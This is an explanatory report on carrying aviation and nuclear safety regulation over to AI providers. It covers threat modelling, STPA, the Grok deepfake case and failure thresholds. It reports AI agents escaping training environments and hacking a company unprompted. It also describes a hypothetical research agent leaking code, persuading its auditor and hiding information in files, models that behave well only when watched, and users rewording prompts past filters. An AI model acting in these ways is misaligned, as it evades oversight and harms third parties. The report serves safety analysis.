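# Safety-critical engineering as a model for regulating AI providers

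## What do aviation and nuclear regulators require, and who wants the same for AI?

Safety-critical engineering is the discipline of designing and running systems whose failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage, such as airliners, nuclear reactors, railway signalling and heart pacemakers. The companies that build and run these systems answer to regulators, who want evidence of safety before a system enters service and keep checking afterwards. Some researchers, and by 2026 some AI companies, want the developers of generative AI to work in a similar way.

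Ice on an aircraft's wing illustrates the basic terms. The ice is a hazard, meaning a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. It is harmless while the aircraft is parked but can reduce the wing's lift at take-off. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Safeguards, or controls, are measures that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as de-icing fluid, a heated wing edge and an inspection before departure. Residual risk is the risk that remains with all the safeguards in place. It is never zero, because fluid wears off and inspectors miss things, so a regulator that approves an aircraft as safe means that it is safe enough.

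A generative AI provider trains a model, a very large mathematical function fitted to text, images and other data, to produce new text, code or pictures on request. The provider usually also runs the model as a service on computers it controls, adds safeguards such as filters and monitors, and uses the model internally, sometimes as an agent that operates software tools with little supervision.

### An airliner from design to service

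A manufacturer that wants to sell a new airliner in the United States applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, the approval of a design. The manufacturer and the FAA first settle which rules the design must meet. The manufacturer's engineers then examine what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions failed. For example, the wheel brakes might not respond after landing, might respond on only one side, or might come on by themselves during take-off, and each of these failures may need a different safeguard. The engineers grade every failure by its effect, from a nuisance for the crew to the loss of the aircraft. The more severe the effect, the rarer the manufacturer must show the failure to be, and no single failure may cause the loss of the aircraft, however unlikely it is.

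The manufacturer then runs laboratory tests and test flights, and sends the results to the FAA with the analysis. The type certificate that the FAA issues at the end covers only the design. The factory needs a separate approval, each aircraft needs a certificate of airworthiness, and the airline needs permission to operate.

Once the FAA has approved a design, a manufacturer that wants to change it in a way that could affect safety must give the agency new evidence. So must any other firm that wants to modify the design, for example to turn a passenger aircraft into a freighter. Manufacturers must also report certain defects found in service. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that probably exists in other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates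 accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot write rules or fine anyone.

In May 1979 an engine tore away from an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago, and 273 people died. Twelve days later the FAA suspended the DC-10's type certificate, which grounded all US DC-10s, and it restored the certificate in July after inspections. The FAA grounded the fleet before the Safety Board had traced the accident to damage that the airline's own maintenance crews had done to the engine mounting.

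### A reactor from licence to inspection

Nuclear regulators put more weight on what happens after something has gone wrong. A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its application includes a long safety analysis that describes the site, the plant, and how the plant would behave in a series of assumed accidents, such as the rupture of the largest cooling pipe. NRC staff and a standing committee of outside experts question the analysis.

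The design principle behind all this is defence in depth, which means using several independent layers of protection so that no single failure releases radioactive material. The fuel is a ceramic that holds most of the dangerous substances. Metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel. Other systems shut the reactor down, cool it in an emergency and supply power if the grid fails, and evacuation plans cover the area around the plant.

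Risk analysts then ask how often all of these could fail together. They start from an initiating event and trace what could happen next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain pipe leaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the main emergency pumps fail one time in 100, and the backup pumps then fail one time in 10. Multiplying the three gives damage to the reactor core by this route about once in a million years, and adding up all the routes gives a total for the plant. The weak spot is the one-in-10 figure, which has to be the chance that the backup pumps fail *given that the main pumps have failed*. If one flood can disable both sets, the true figure is close to one. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a single tsunami disabled most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

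The NRC permanently stations its own inspectors at every operating plant it licenses, with free access to the site and its records. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. No accident had occurred, but the operators' attention was a safeguard, and the NRC treated its failure as sufficient reason for a shutdown.

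### Burden of proof

In both industries the burden of proof lies with the company. A new airliner stays on the ground until its manufacturer has shown the FAA that it is safe. Companies make their case in writing, so an investigator can see years later what the engineers assumed. Approval is also conditional, and a regulator can withdraw it from a machine already in commercial use, as happened with the DC-10 and the Peach Bottom nuclear plant.

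Some safety rules prescribe a design, while others set a goal and require proof that it has been met. As an example of the first kind, FAA rules require one standard type of emergency exit to be at least 24 inches wide and 48 inches high, which anyone can check by measuring. As an example of the second, the manufacturer of a large airliner must show that a full load of passengers and crew can get out within 90 seconds with half of the exits out of use, but is largely free to decide how to arrange the cabin to achieve this. British nuclear regulators strongly favour goals. The operator must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and argue that it has done so in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins et al., 2026) traces how AI researchers adopted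 safety cases from such industries.

Prescriptive rules are easy to enforce, but the regulator has to know the right design before writing them, and nobody knows a requirement for generative models equivalent to the 48-inch aircraft exit. Goal-based rules leave room for designs the regulator never thought of, but they assume that the company can prove it has met the goal and that the regulator is competent to judge the proof.

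### Five demands on AI providers

Carried over to AI, the discipline comes down to five demands.

- **Threat models.** The provider writes down who or what could cause harm, by what route, to whom, and which safeguards stand in the way. This takes the place of the hazard assessment, with the difference that an AI provider has to reckon with people who set out to defeat its safeguards.
- **Failure thresholds.** The provider commits itself in advance to a measured level of failure at which a stated action, such as halting a release, becomes due.
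- **Versioned controls.** The provider records every version of every safeguard, so that anyone entitled can learn what was in force on a given day. Airlines already keep such records of the mandatory repairs to each aircraft.
- **Post-incident review.** After an accident or a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, someone other than the provider establishes what happened.
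- **Regulator access to evidence.** Officials see the test results and records themselves, and do not have to rely on the provider's summary.

Proponents ask for different parts of this, and they disagree most about what should happen to a provider that cannot make its case.

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and demanding version of this approach for AI. A regulator would name the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and a developer would have to prove that its activities stay below those levels. A lack of clear evidence of danger would not be enough to let the developer go ahead. The paper gives eight example categories, from biological weapons to economic shock, each with an example threshold. It explicitly cites nuclear regulation as a precedent, noting that American reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below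 one in 10,000 years.

Much of the paper concerns what could count as proof. One kind of evidence comes from a model's outputs. In a "sandwiching" experiment, a novice trains a model on a task by giving it feedback, and an expert then checks whether the model learned the task or only learned to give answers that look right to a novice. A second kind comes from a model's internal workings. Testers could train some models to follow instructions only when somebody is watching, place them in a batch of models that all behave identically, and see whether the developer's tools can identify them. A third kind comes from how the developer built the model, ideally with mathematical guarantees. Wasil and colleagues also want evidence of how well the organisation protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), whether it could stop a dangerous system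 at short notice, and what its safety culture is like. For safety culture, they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends expert teams to nuclear plants to watch procedures, read documents and interview staff.

The paper acknowledges that little of this existed. By 2024, research on model internals had not produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety case, and there were few formal guarantees for any leading model. A regulator who applied the scheme strictly at that time would probably have had to refuse every applicant, which could be seen as either a flaw in the scheme or its purpose. In aviation, applicants must wait until they can prove a design safe. The paper proposes the same rule for the most capable AI systems but would exempt smaller and lower-risk ones. It contrasts this with the main American guidance of the time, the National Institute of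 Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed regulating AI along the lines of the FAA in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Providers whose models exceed a certain amount of computing power would have to submit them to a qualified third party, which would test for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a model's release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, and there would be protections against political favouritism. Providers would also have to secure their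 model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

Of the five demands, the essay best covers outside testing and the power to withdraw approval. It asks for incident reports but does not provide for an independent body to investigate them. It also does not mention recording changes to safeguards, although recording changes is a large part of keeping an aircraft in service. Its closest equivalent to a failure threshold is the phrase "high standards of safety." Some of the vagueness is deliberate. Amodei says Anthropic learned from its own voluntary safety policy that, with a fixed list of requirements, items that matter little may take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list. That is an argument for setting goals rather than prescribing how to meet them. He reserves nuclear-style control for a later stage, when the most powerful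 systems may look less like airliners and more like weapons material.

The proposal went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The article also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has moved in the same direction with more reservations. It published its own plan for federal rules eight days before Amodei's essay. Under that plan, the outside evaluator cannot block a release, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts the two proposals on this point. OpenAI's tone was more urgent by 9 September 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) did not mention aircraft or reactors, but he called on the company's behalf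 for mandatory national rules with common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. These rules were aimed at the handful of laboratories that build the most capable systems.

OpenAI made the comparison on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company wrote that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Amodei's tests govern release, as a type certificate governs an aircraft's entry into service. OpenAI's requirement would apply during training, which makes it closer to the permit a utility needs before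 it builds a reactor. The earlier checkpoint seems more sensible for systems that can do damage from inside the laboratory.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's models, does not think the company is close to this standard. After leaving, he wrote in *The Atlantic* of a "broken" culture of hurrying from one launch to the next. He wants the layered redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant or a busy airport, so that an ordinary human error cannot end in disaster, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*.

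### The case for relying on competition and liability

The main opposing view is that AI companies already have enough reason to be careful. Its best-known advocates in September 2026 were Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Both spoke on 15 September, three days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down together.

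Zuckerberg argues that companies that neglect alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) will lose business because people won't use agents that fail to do what they ask, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. He also argues that a company whose model causes harm faces "significant" liability, and that a company can act on these incentives by itself. Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to make it more secure, without asking its rivals to do the same, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach on an AI slowdown* (2026).

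Zuckerberg was arguing against a coordinated slowdown, which is different from FAA-style testing. In the same post, he described the use of independent evaluators as "industry best practice" (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). He did not mention any duty to use them or any consequence if the evaluators are unhappy.

Huang goes further and wants no new law. He says a company that doubts the safety of its product should not release it, and one that feels it is losing control should pause, fix the problem and carry on. "The market forces are already there," he said, as reported in Business Today's *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*. According to RBC-Ukraine's summary in *Закони не потрібні* ("Laws are not needed"), he thinks existing product-liability law covers the risks. He had already argued in July, in Axios' *Jensen Huang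 is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), that policymakers should not restrict a technology because of scenarios that have not materialised.

The argument from customers holds only for harms that customers notice and mind. A customer who asks for help with a break-in and gets it has no complaint. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got out of their training environments and carried out two hacks whose victims were not customers. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites these incidents as a cause of the whole dispute. The argument is stronger in aviation, where the people most at risk from an unsafe airliner are mostly ticket-buyers, but no government relies on them to keep airliners safe.

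Liability is the stronger half of the case, because third parties can sue. Settlements can also be large. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Thomas notes, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, though it admitted no wrongdoing. But a settlement comes after the alleged harm, and a court cannot extract more than a company owns, so liability is a weak deterrent against the largest accidents. Congress limited the liability of American reactor operators in 1957 because private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear catastrophe, and the country has since relied mainly on licensing and inspection to keep reactors safe.

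Claimants also need evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI laboratories disclose so little about their testing and safeguards that it is hard to establish who is liable for harm. Its proposed remedy is largely safety documentation, and it borrows from nuclear energy and aviation software. If this is right, anyone who wants to rely on the courts has a reason to support at least the documentation requirements of the safety-critical model.

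Both camps have money at stake. Huang's critics point out that Nvidia sells the chips and gains from fast AI development, and Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. These interests don't show whether either side's arguments are good.

Huang's point about scenarios that have not materialised is harder to dismiss, partly because Amodei used to hold something close to it. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought binding rules were premature, since nobody knew what form the risks would take and an early law might miss them, so the company backed transparency laws instead. He changed his mind when Anthropic's Mythos Preview model showed that AI could seriously threaten computer security, and he expects biological risks to come next. The two men therefore disagree less about principle than about whether there is enough evidence to justify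 binding rules. Amodei has the stronger argument at least on cyberattacks, given the hacks of that summer, but the case for rules on biological weapons and loss of control still rests on forecasts.

Nuclear power and aviation offer precedents for regulating a technology before and after it enters commercial use. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before any commercial reactor was running. It first regulated aircraft in 1926, after years of crashes. Aviation companies encouraged it to do so because they had concluded that the public would not fly until someone other than the companies vouched for the planes.

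## What should a provider's threat model contain?

The first of the five demands is a written threat model, which draws on two kinds of work that engineers usually keep apart. In a hazard analysis, they work out what can go wrong with a system, whether or not anyone intends it, such as a valve sticking or a pilot misreading a dial. In threat modelling, which comes from security, they work out who might want to make the system go wrong, and how. The two need different methods because attackers learn. A thief who finds the one unlocked door will keep using it, whereas a valve that sticks once in 10,000 operations does so at random.

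A generative AI provider's threat model should cover both accidents and deliberate misuse. A photo-editing service may return a nude figure to a user who only wanted a beach in the background. Another user may try to undress a classmate in a photo, rewording the request until the filters let it through. The model itself can also cause harm when it runs as an agent, because it can pursue a goal by means that nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without any person telling them to.

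### Methods for finding hazards

Fault tree analysis starts from the accident and works back to its causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. For the photo service, the event at the top of the tree might be "the service delivers a sexual image of a real person". This happens only if the filter on requests misses the request *and* the filter on finished pictures misses the picture. The request filter might miss the request because the user chose unusual words, *or* because the user wrote in a language the filter handles badly, *or* because an engineer had switched the filter off. The analyst continues down each branch, then looks for the smallest combinations of failures that lead to the top event. If a single failure is enough, that safeguard has no backup.

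Engineers often attach probabilities to the branches. As an invented example, suppose the request filter misses one bad request in 100 and the picture filter independently misses one bad picture in 50, so one attempt in 5,000 succeeds. This is a fair estimate for accidents but a poor one for attacks, because a user who tries 100 different wordings has about a 2% chance of finding one that works and can then share it with everyone else.

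Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military set out in a 1949 procedure, works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists every part of the system, each way that part can fail, the effect of each failure, how bad it would be, and how anyone would notice. The method is tedious but good at finding parts nobody had thought about. However, it considers failures one at a time, and it misses accidents in which every part works as intended. For example, an editing tool that alters any photograph and a social network that publishes every reply can both work as intended and together put a sexual picture of a woman underneath her own post.

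System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed, deals with accidents of that sort. It treats safety as a matter of control. A controller is any person, team or program that gives commands to something else and gets information back. The analyst draws all the controllers and the commands between them, and then takes each command in turn and considers four ways it could be dangerous:

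- nobody gives it when it is needed
- someone gives it when it does harm
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or goes on too long

The analyst then looks for why a controller might do this. Often the controller has a wrong picture of the situation, perhaps because the procedure predates a change to the system.

### STPA at an imaginary AI company

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapted STPA to AI systems, which have opaque workings and uncertain abilities, and concluded that it could reveal sources of harm in both development and operation. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a case closer to the frontier, an AI company that uses one of its own models as a research agent.

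The hypothetical company does not know whether it can trust its agent, which can plan and run experiments, read and write files in an internal code repository, and browse the web. The risk is that the agent will send secret code outside the company. Mylius took this setting and its safeguards from an earlier sketch of a safety case. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent both score the agent's work for signs of misbehavior. A human auditor inspects the doubtful cases, software clears the agent's memory, and a team of developers can shut everything down.

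Mylius began with six losses that the company would not accept, from stolen intellectual property to legal trouble, and examined the theft further. He took 18 hazards from an existing threat model, of which the plainest is "the agent transmits sensitive data to external entities". Reversing a hazard gives a constraint, in this case that the agent must not transmit such data. He then mapped the people, teams and programs in the system, with their commands and the feedback they receive, and asked the four questions about each command. The command to shut down, for example, is dangerous if the developers never give it during a leak, or give it late. The company loses work if they give it when there is no leak, or if the shutdown lasts too long. Finally, he picked four unsafe commands and looked for explanations.

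- The developers notice a leak and delay the shutdown because the company wants its research finished, and the security staff lack the authority to insist.
- The memory-clearing function has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is really gone.
- The agent talks the human auditor into passing suspicious work. This takes both a persuadable auditor and a channel through which the agent can do the persuading.
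- The agent carries information from one task to the next in files it may legitimately use, which the designers had thought of only as a place for work.

Only the memory bug is a broken component of the kind that a failure mode analysis would catch.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that "may be missed" by unstructured methods. The caution is warranted, because he did not give the same system to two teams and compare their results. He compared STPA with the earlier sketch, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and a good workshop might well have thought of commercial pressure on the shutdown team. He also says that other systematic methods might find the same things. The best practical evidence he cites comes from outside AI safety. Two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to study the reliability of a service and found defects whose earlier discovery would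 probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but it is Google's own judgement, made with hindsight. Mylius recommends a small pilot at a real AI company to track cost and count new findings, which is about as much as the evidence supports.

### How strong an attacker?

None of these methods determines how capable an attacker the provider should plan for. Nuclear regulators set this by rule. The NRC issues a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant's guards and barriers must be able to defeat. The public version describes attackers who are well trained, heavily armed and willing to die. They may come in several groups with help from an insider, and they may use vehicle bombs, boats or a cyberattack. The detailed version is secret. The NRC stages a mock assault on each plant at least once every three years to test its defences.

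The description also marks where the operator's duty ends. American rules do not require a power company to design its plant against an attack by an enemy state, which is the government's responsibility. A provider could set a similar limit. The photo service might commit to withstanding thousands of ordinary users who copy each other's tricks, plus a few skilled people who spend a week attacking it. It would not commit to stopping a person who downloads someone else's model and removes the filters at home. Testers would then know what to simulate, and after a failure nobody could argue that the attacker was unreasonably clever unless the attacker fell outside the description.

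The comparison is imperfect because armed attacks on reactors are very rare, whereas a popular AI service meets hostile users every day and each attempt takes them almost no effort or money. A provider therefore needs to specify how many attackers it expects and how many attempts they will make, as well as how skilled they are.

### A worked example

A threat record that someone can act on needs ten fields. The example below gives them for the photo service, with numbers linking each assumption to its test.

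| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Ordinary users in large numbers, who copy each other; a smaller group that hunts for gaps in the filters and shares them |
| Resources | An account, a photograph from social media, a few minutes |
| Route | The user uploads or selects a photograph and asks for a sexual edit; the user or the service then publishes the result |
| Victim | The person in the photograph, who is often not a customer and may be a child |
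| Severity | Grave and hard to undo: humiliation, blackmail, lost work. Worse the more people see the picture |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and on finished pictures; limits on editing photographs of real people; account bans; a fast route for complaints |
| Assumptions | (1) The filters catch disguised requests as well as plain ones. (2) Few users will try, and staff can trace them. (3) Only the user sees the result. (4) Staff can switch the feature off within an hour |
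| Tests | (1) Before each release, testers try to defeat the filters, using photographs of consenting adults. (2) Staff count attempts daily and investigate a jump. (3) Anyone who adds the tool to a new product checks who will see its output. (4) Staff rehearse the switch-off every quarter |
| Owner | A named manager with the authority to withdraw the feature |
| Review date | Every quarter, and before any change to the model, the filters or the places where the tool appears |

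Some assumptions are hard to test directly. In many countries, creating a sexual image of a child is a crime, even if the purpose is to test a filter. Testers would instead have to check, for example, that the service recognises a child in an ordinary photograph and refuses to alter the child's clothing.

### Grok's image tool

This threat became real on a very large scale in the winter of 2025–26. The case involved Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, whose sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. The most detailed official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). PIPEDA is Canada's privacy law for businesses.

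People could use Grok in a private chat on X, through a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account, which answered in the public thread. The @Grok account could make images from March 2025 and edit them from about a month later. In July xAI replaced the underlying image model with Grok Imagine, which was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. On 23 and 24 December it added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. Within days, users were getting round the safeguards to make sexual images of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children, though the commissioner took no position on the total.

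Both companies had written privacy impact assessments. In its own, xAI acknowledged that someone could use the model to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail, but it rated the occasional production of sexual deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards. One safeguard was a cap on use by people who had not logged in, which was supposed to push bad actors towards accounts that xAI could trace and ban. This makes sense against a few people acting in secret, but according to the commissioner, xAI did not consider that a large number of users might make such images.

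xAI also saw no need for a separate assessment of @Grok, because the account processed no new kinds of data and merely offered another way to reach existing features. But a picture made in the app stayed private unless the user shared it, while @Grok published its pictures to everyone who could see the thread, and the commissioner found that the trouble occurred mainly there. X Corp., for its part, had assessed the image model of December 2024. It did not update that assessment to include Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the new model arrived and more than two months after the scandal.

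The response was slow for a feature that a company can switch off remotely. X Corp. started its crisis protocol on 28 December. xAI blocked such requests to @Grok on 8 January and extended the block to its other versions of Grok on 14 January. X Corp. later reported that violations had fallen by about half, but did not establish a baseline. xAI supplied no figures for its separate app.

The companies reject the findings. They say they take all reasonable steps, that users bear the main responsibility for what they generate, and that "adversarial users" deliberately circumvented the safeguards. The last point is a weak defence, since such users are the reason for having a threat model. A fairer objection is that a privacy assessment is not a full threat model, and X Corp. claimed to have done a security assessment as well. The companies refused to suspend Grok Imagine but promised independent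 audits and quarterly evidence that the new safeguards work.

The EU's Digital Services Act already required platforms to assess such risks. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission announced an inquiry into whether X had assessed the risks of adding Grok's functions and sent the Commission a report before deploying them. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" with adequate controls. Vergnolle's article is an opinion piece about a forthcoming study, and the Commission's investigation was still open when she published it in December.

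Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is examining the same failure. The Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026) reports that Ofcom is asking whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. Ofcom had reached no finding by mid-October, when it narrowed the investigation to duties concerning illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It had decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case (Digital Policy Alert, 2026), so under this law it can question the company that publishes the pictures but not the one that makes them. An STPA diagram would have shown both companies together, with the Edit button and the public reply between them.

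### What providers and the EU Code ask for

AI providers write threat models, but mostly for much larger disasters. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of 12 providers. Eleven cover chemical or biological weapons, most cover cyberattacks, and half cover AI that automates AI research. Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation and misalignment. Only the Canadian company Cohere lists child sexual exploitation. For xAI, METR lists loss of control and malicious use, with weapons and cyberattacks as examples. Most of these policies are about catastrophe, so the omission is deliberate, but it left the Grok threat to be covered by privacy and platform assessments that nobody had kept up to date.

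The policies also differ in how they use scenarios. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each category of risk it tracks, and an internal safety group must approve each one. Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then asks what minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Meta comes closest to a design basis threat. It describes attackers by skill and resources, such as a small cell with little expertise or a well-funded group of specialists, and sets its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" them to carry out an attack. The word "uniquely" is a problem because, if two companies release equally dangerous models, each can point out that the attacker could have used the other one.

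Mylius looked at how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI identify hazards. In their published frameworks, he found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. These frameworks are summaries, and the companies' private documents may be better. Outsiders can't tell, so he wants companies to name their method publicly.

The EU has gone further on paper. Its 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (GPAI means general-purpose AI) sets out how providers of the most advanced models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. *AI Act Documents*, by the experts who led the drafting, describes the Code as a voluntary tool. A signatory has to develop risk scenarios for every systemic risk it identifies. It must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.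 It must also look for others, including threats to fundamental rights, but it decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. The Code generally calls for methods at least as good as the state of the art. The EU's AI Office could usefully ask signatories whether a workshop meets that standard when STPA and fault trees are available.

The chapter applies to models, not the AI systems built around them, although it asks providers to consider the surrounding software where they can foresee it. In the Grok case, much of the danger came from that software. The same image model was a smaller threat in a private app than behind an account that published its answers. A provider could write a thorough scenario about its model's abilities and still omit dangerous features of the surrounding software, such as the button.

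### The list will always be incomplete

No list of threats for a general-purpose model can be complete, because users keep finding uses for it that its developers never imagined. Such a model can write malware, help someone commit fraud or make fake nude images of a stranger. A reactor, by contrast, can harm the public in a limited number of ways, nearly all of which involve the release of radioactive material. A bad list may even do harm if the provider guards only against the threats on it and the regulator checks only those. Amodei has complained that fixed compliance lists turn out to miss some of the largest risks, and the same is true of threat models.

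Threat models are incomplete, but that does not explain what happened with Grok, because xAI had already listed the threat. It misjudged how many people would try, and it did not reassess the threat when the route to the victim changed. Somebody could have checked the assumptions behind both errors in the spring of 2025, when @Grok began editing pictures in public.

Starting from losses also shortens the list, because there are far more ways to misuse an image editor than kinds of victim or injury. A provider that has listed "a real person appears in a sexual image without consent" does not need to foresee every prompt that could produce such an image. It can look for these images in samples of its output and in complaints, and treat each one as evidence that some assumption has failed. Mylius adds that if a provider has linked every safeguard to a hazard and an assumption, staff can see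 which parts of their safety argument to rewrite when an incident disproves that assumption. A template that METR (2025) based largely on the EU Code allows for this by including open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, a list of events that trigger a review, and a log of changes.

In 1994 the NRC added vehicle bombs to its list of threats, the design basis threat, before anyone had used one against an American reactor. It did so after two events in February 1993: a man drove a station wagon through the gate of the Three Mile Island plant and into the turbine building, and later that month terrorists set off a van bomb under the World Trade Center.

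This kind of revision is limited because a provider can only monitor the assumptions it has noticed. xAI wrote down that traceable accounts would discourage abuse, but apparently never wrote down its assumption that there would be few abusers. People seldom record what they take for granted. STPA's four questions help expose such assumptions, as do outside testers who don't share them, but some will still go unnoticed.

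The other limit is time. xAI could have treated the first few hundred Grok images as a warning and acted before there were millions. If a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, the first failure the provider observed might be the catastrophe. For threats of that kind, the provider has to test its assumptions before release and leave a wide margin for the ones it has missed.

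## Can a safety failure threshold for AI be measured?

A threat model lists what the safeguards have to stop, but it doesn't specify how often they may fail. Aviation and nuclear engineers have used numerical limits for decades, the best known being one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Regulators derived that figure by dividing up a historical accident rate, and nobody has demonstrated a failure rate that low by testing a whole system.

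### Where one in a billion comes from

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out the derivation in its guidance on aircraft systems. Regulators started from the historical record, which showed roughly one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents began with a failure in the aircraft's own systems, which makes one per 10 million hours, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. But manufacturers analyse failures one at a time, so each failure needed its own limit. The regulators assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and they gave each an equal share:

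1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to one kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 60,000 hours accumulates 60 million hours, so a failure exactly at the limit has about a 6% chance of happening during the fleet's life.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a plant. Americans' risk of accidental death was then about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the limit for a reactor is 5 in 10 million a year. Nobody can observe a risk that small, so engineers use limits on two earlier events instead. Core damage should happen less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation, and a large release of radioactive material before the neighbours can leave should happen less than once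 in 100,000 years. The second limit meets the original goal if such a release would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of killing any given person living near the plant. For new designs, the NRC aims for less than one large release in a million years of operation.

The actual record has been worse than these targets. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three Fukushima units make five meltdowns in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Chernobyl's design would not have been licensed in the United States, and later plants may well be better. Still, a calculated frequency will be too low if the analysis leaves out accidents that could happen.

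British law instead requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning comes from a 1949 court case over a miner who died when an unsupported stretch of underground roadway collapsed. The employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it.

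Suppose a safeguard lasts 30 years and cuts the chance of an accident that would kill 10 people from 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 100,000. Over that time, it would save an average of 0.027 lives, worth £54,000 at £2 million a life. If the safeguard costs £100,000, the operator should still fit it, because a cost about twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it costs £5 million, the operator can refuse. Britain's Health and Safety Executive also sets outer limits. It normally regards a member of the public's risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million a year.

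Aviation's failure threshold was derived from an accident record. AI providers cannot derive one this way for the worst harms, because there is no such record to start from. No AI model has yet caused a pandemic, for example. They could use this method for more common harms, such as fraud or sexual deepfakes, where there are plenty of cases to count.

### Three kinds of threshold

The aviation and nuclear figures are risk thresholds, which limit the probability of a harm of a given size. AI providers mostly publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A failure-rate threshold limits how often a safeguard, or the model itself, fails in a stated test. A model's risk can change even when its capability stays the same. For example, a model that could teach a novice to make nerve gas is very dangerous without a filter but may be tolerably safe behind a good one.

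California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a numerical threshold for the size of a harm but not for its likelihood. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A provider therefore cannot calculate whether a risk meets the definition.

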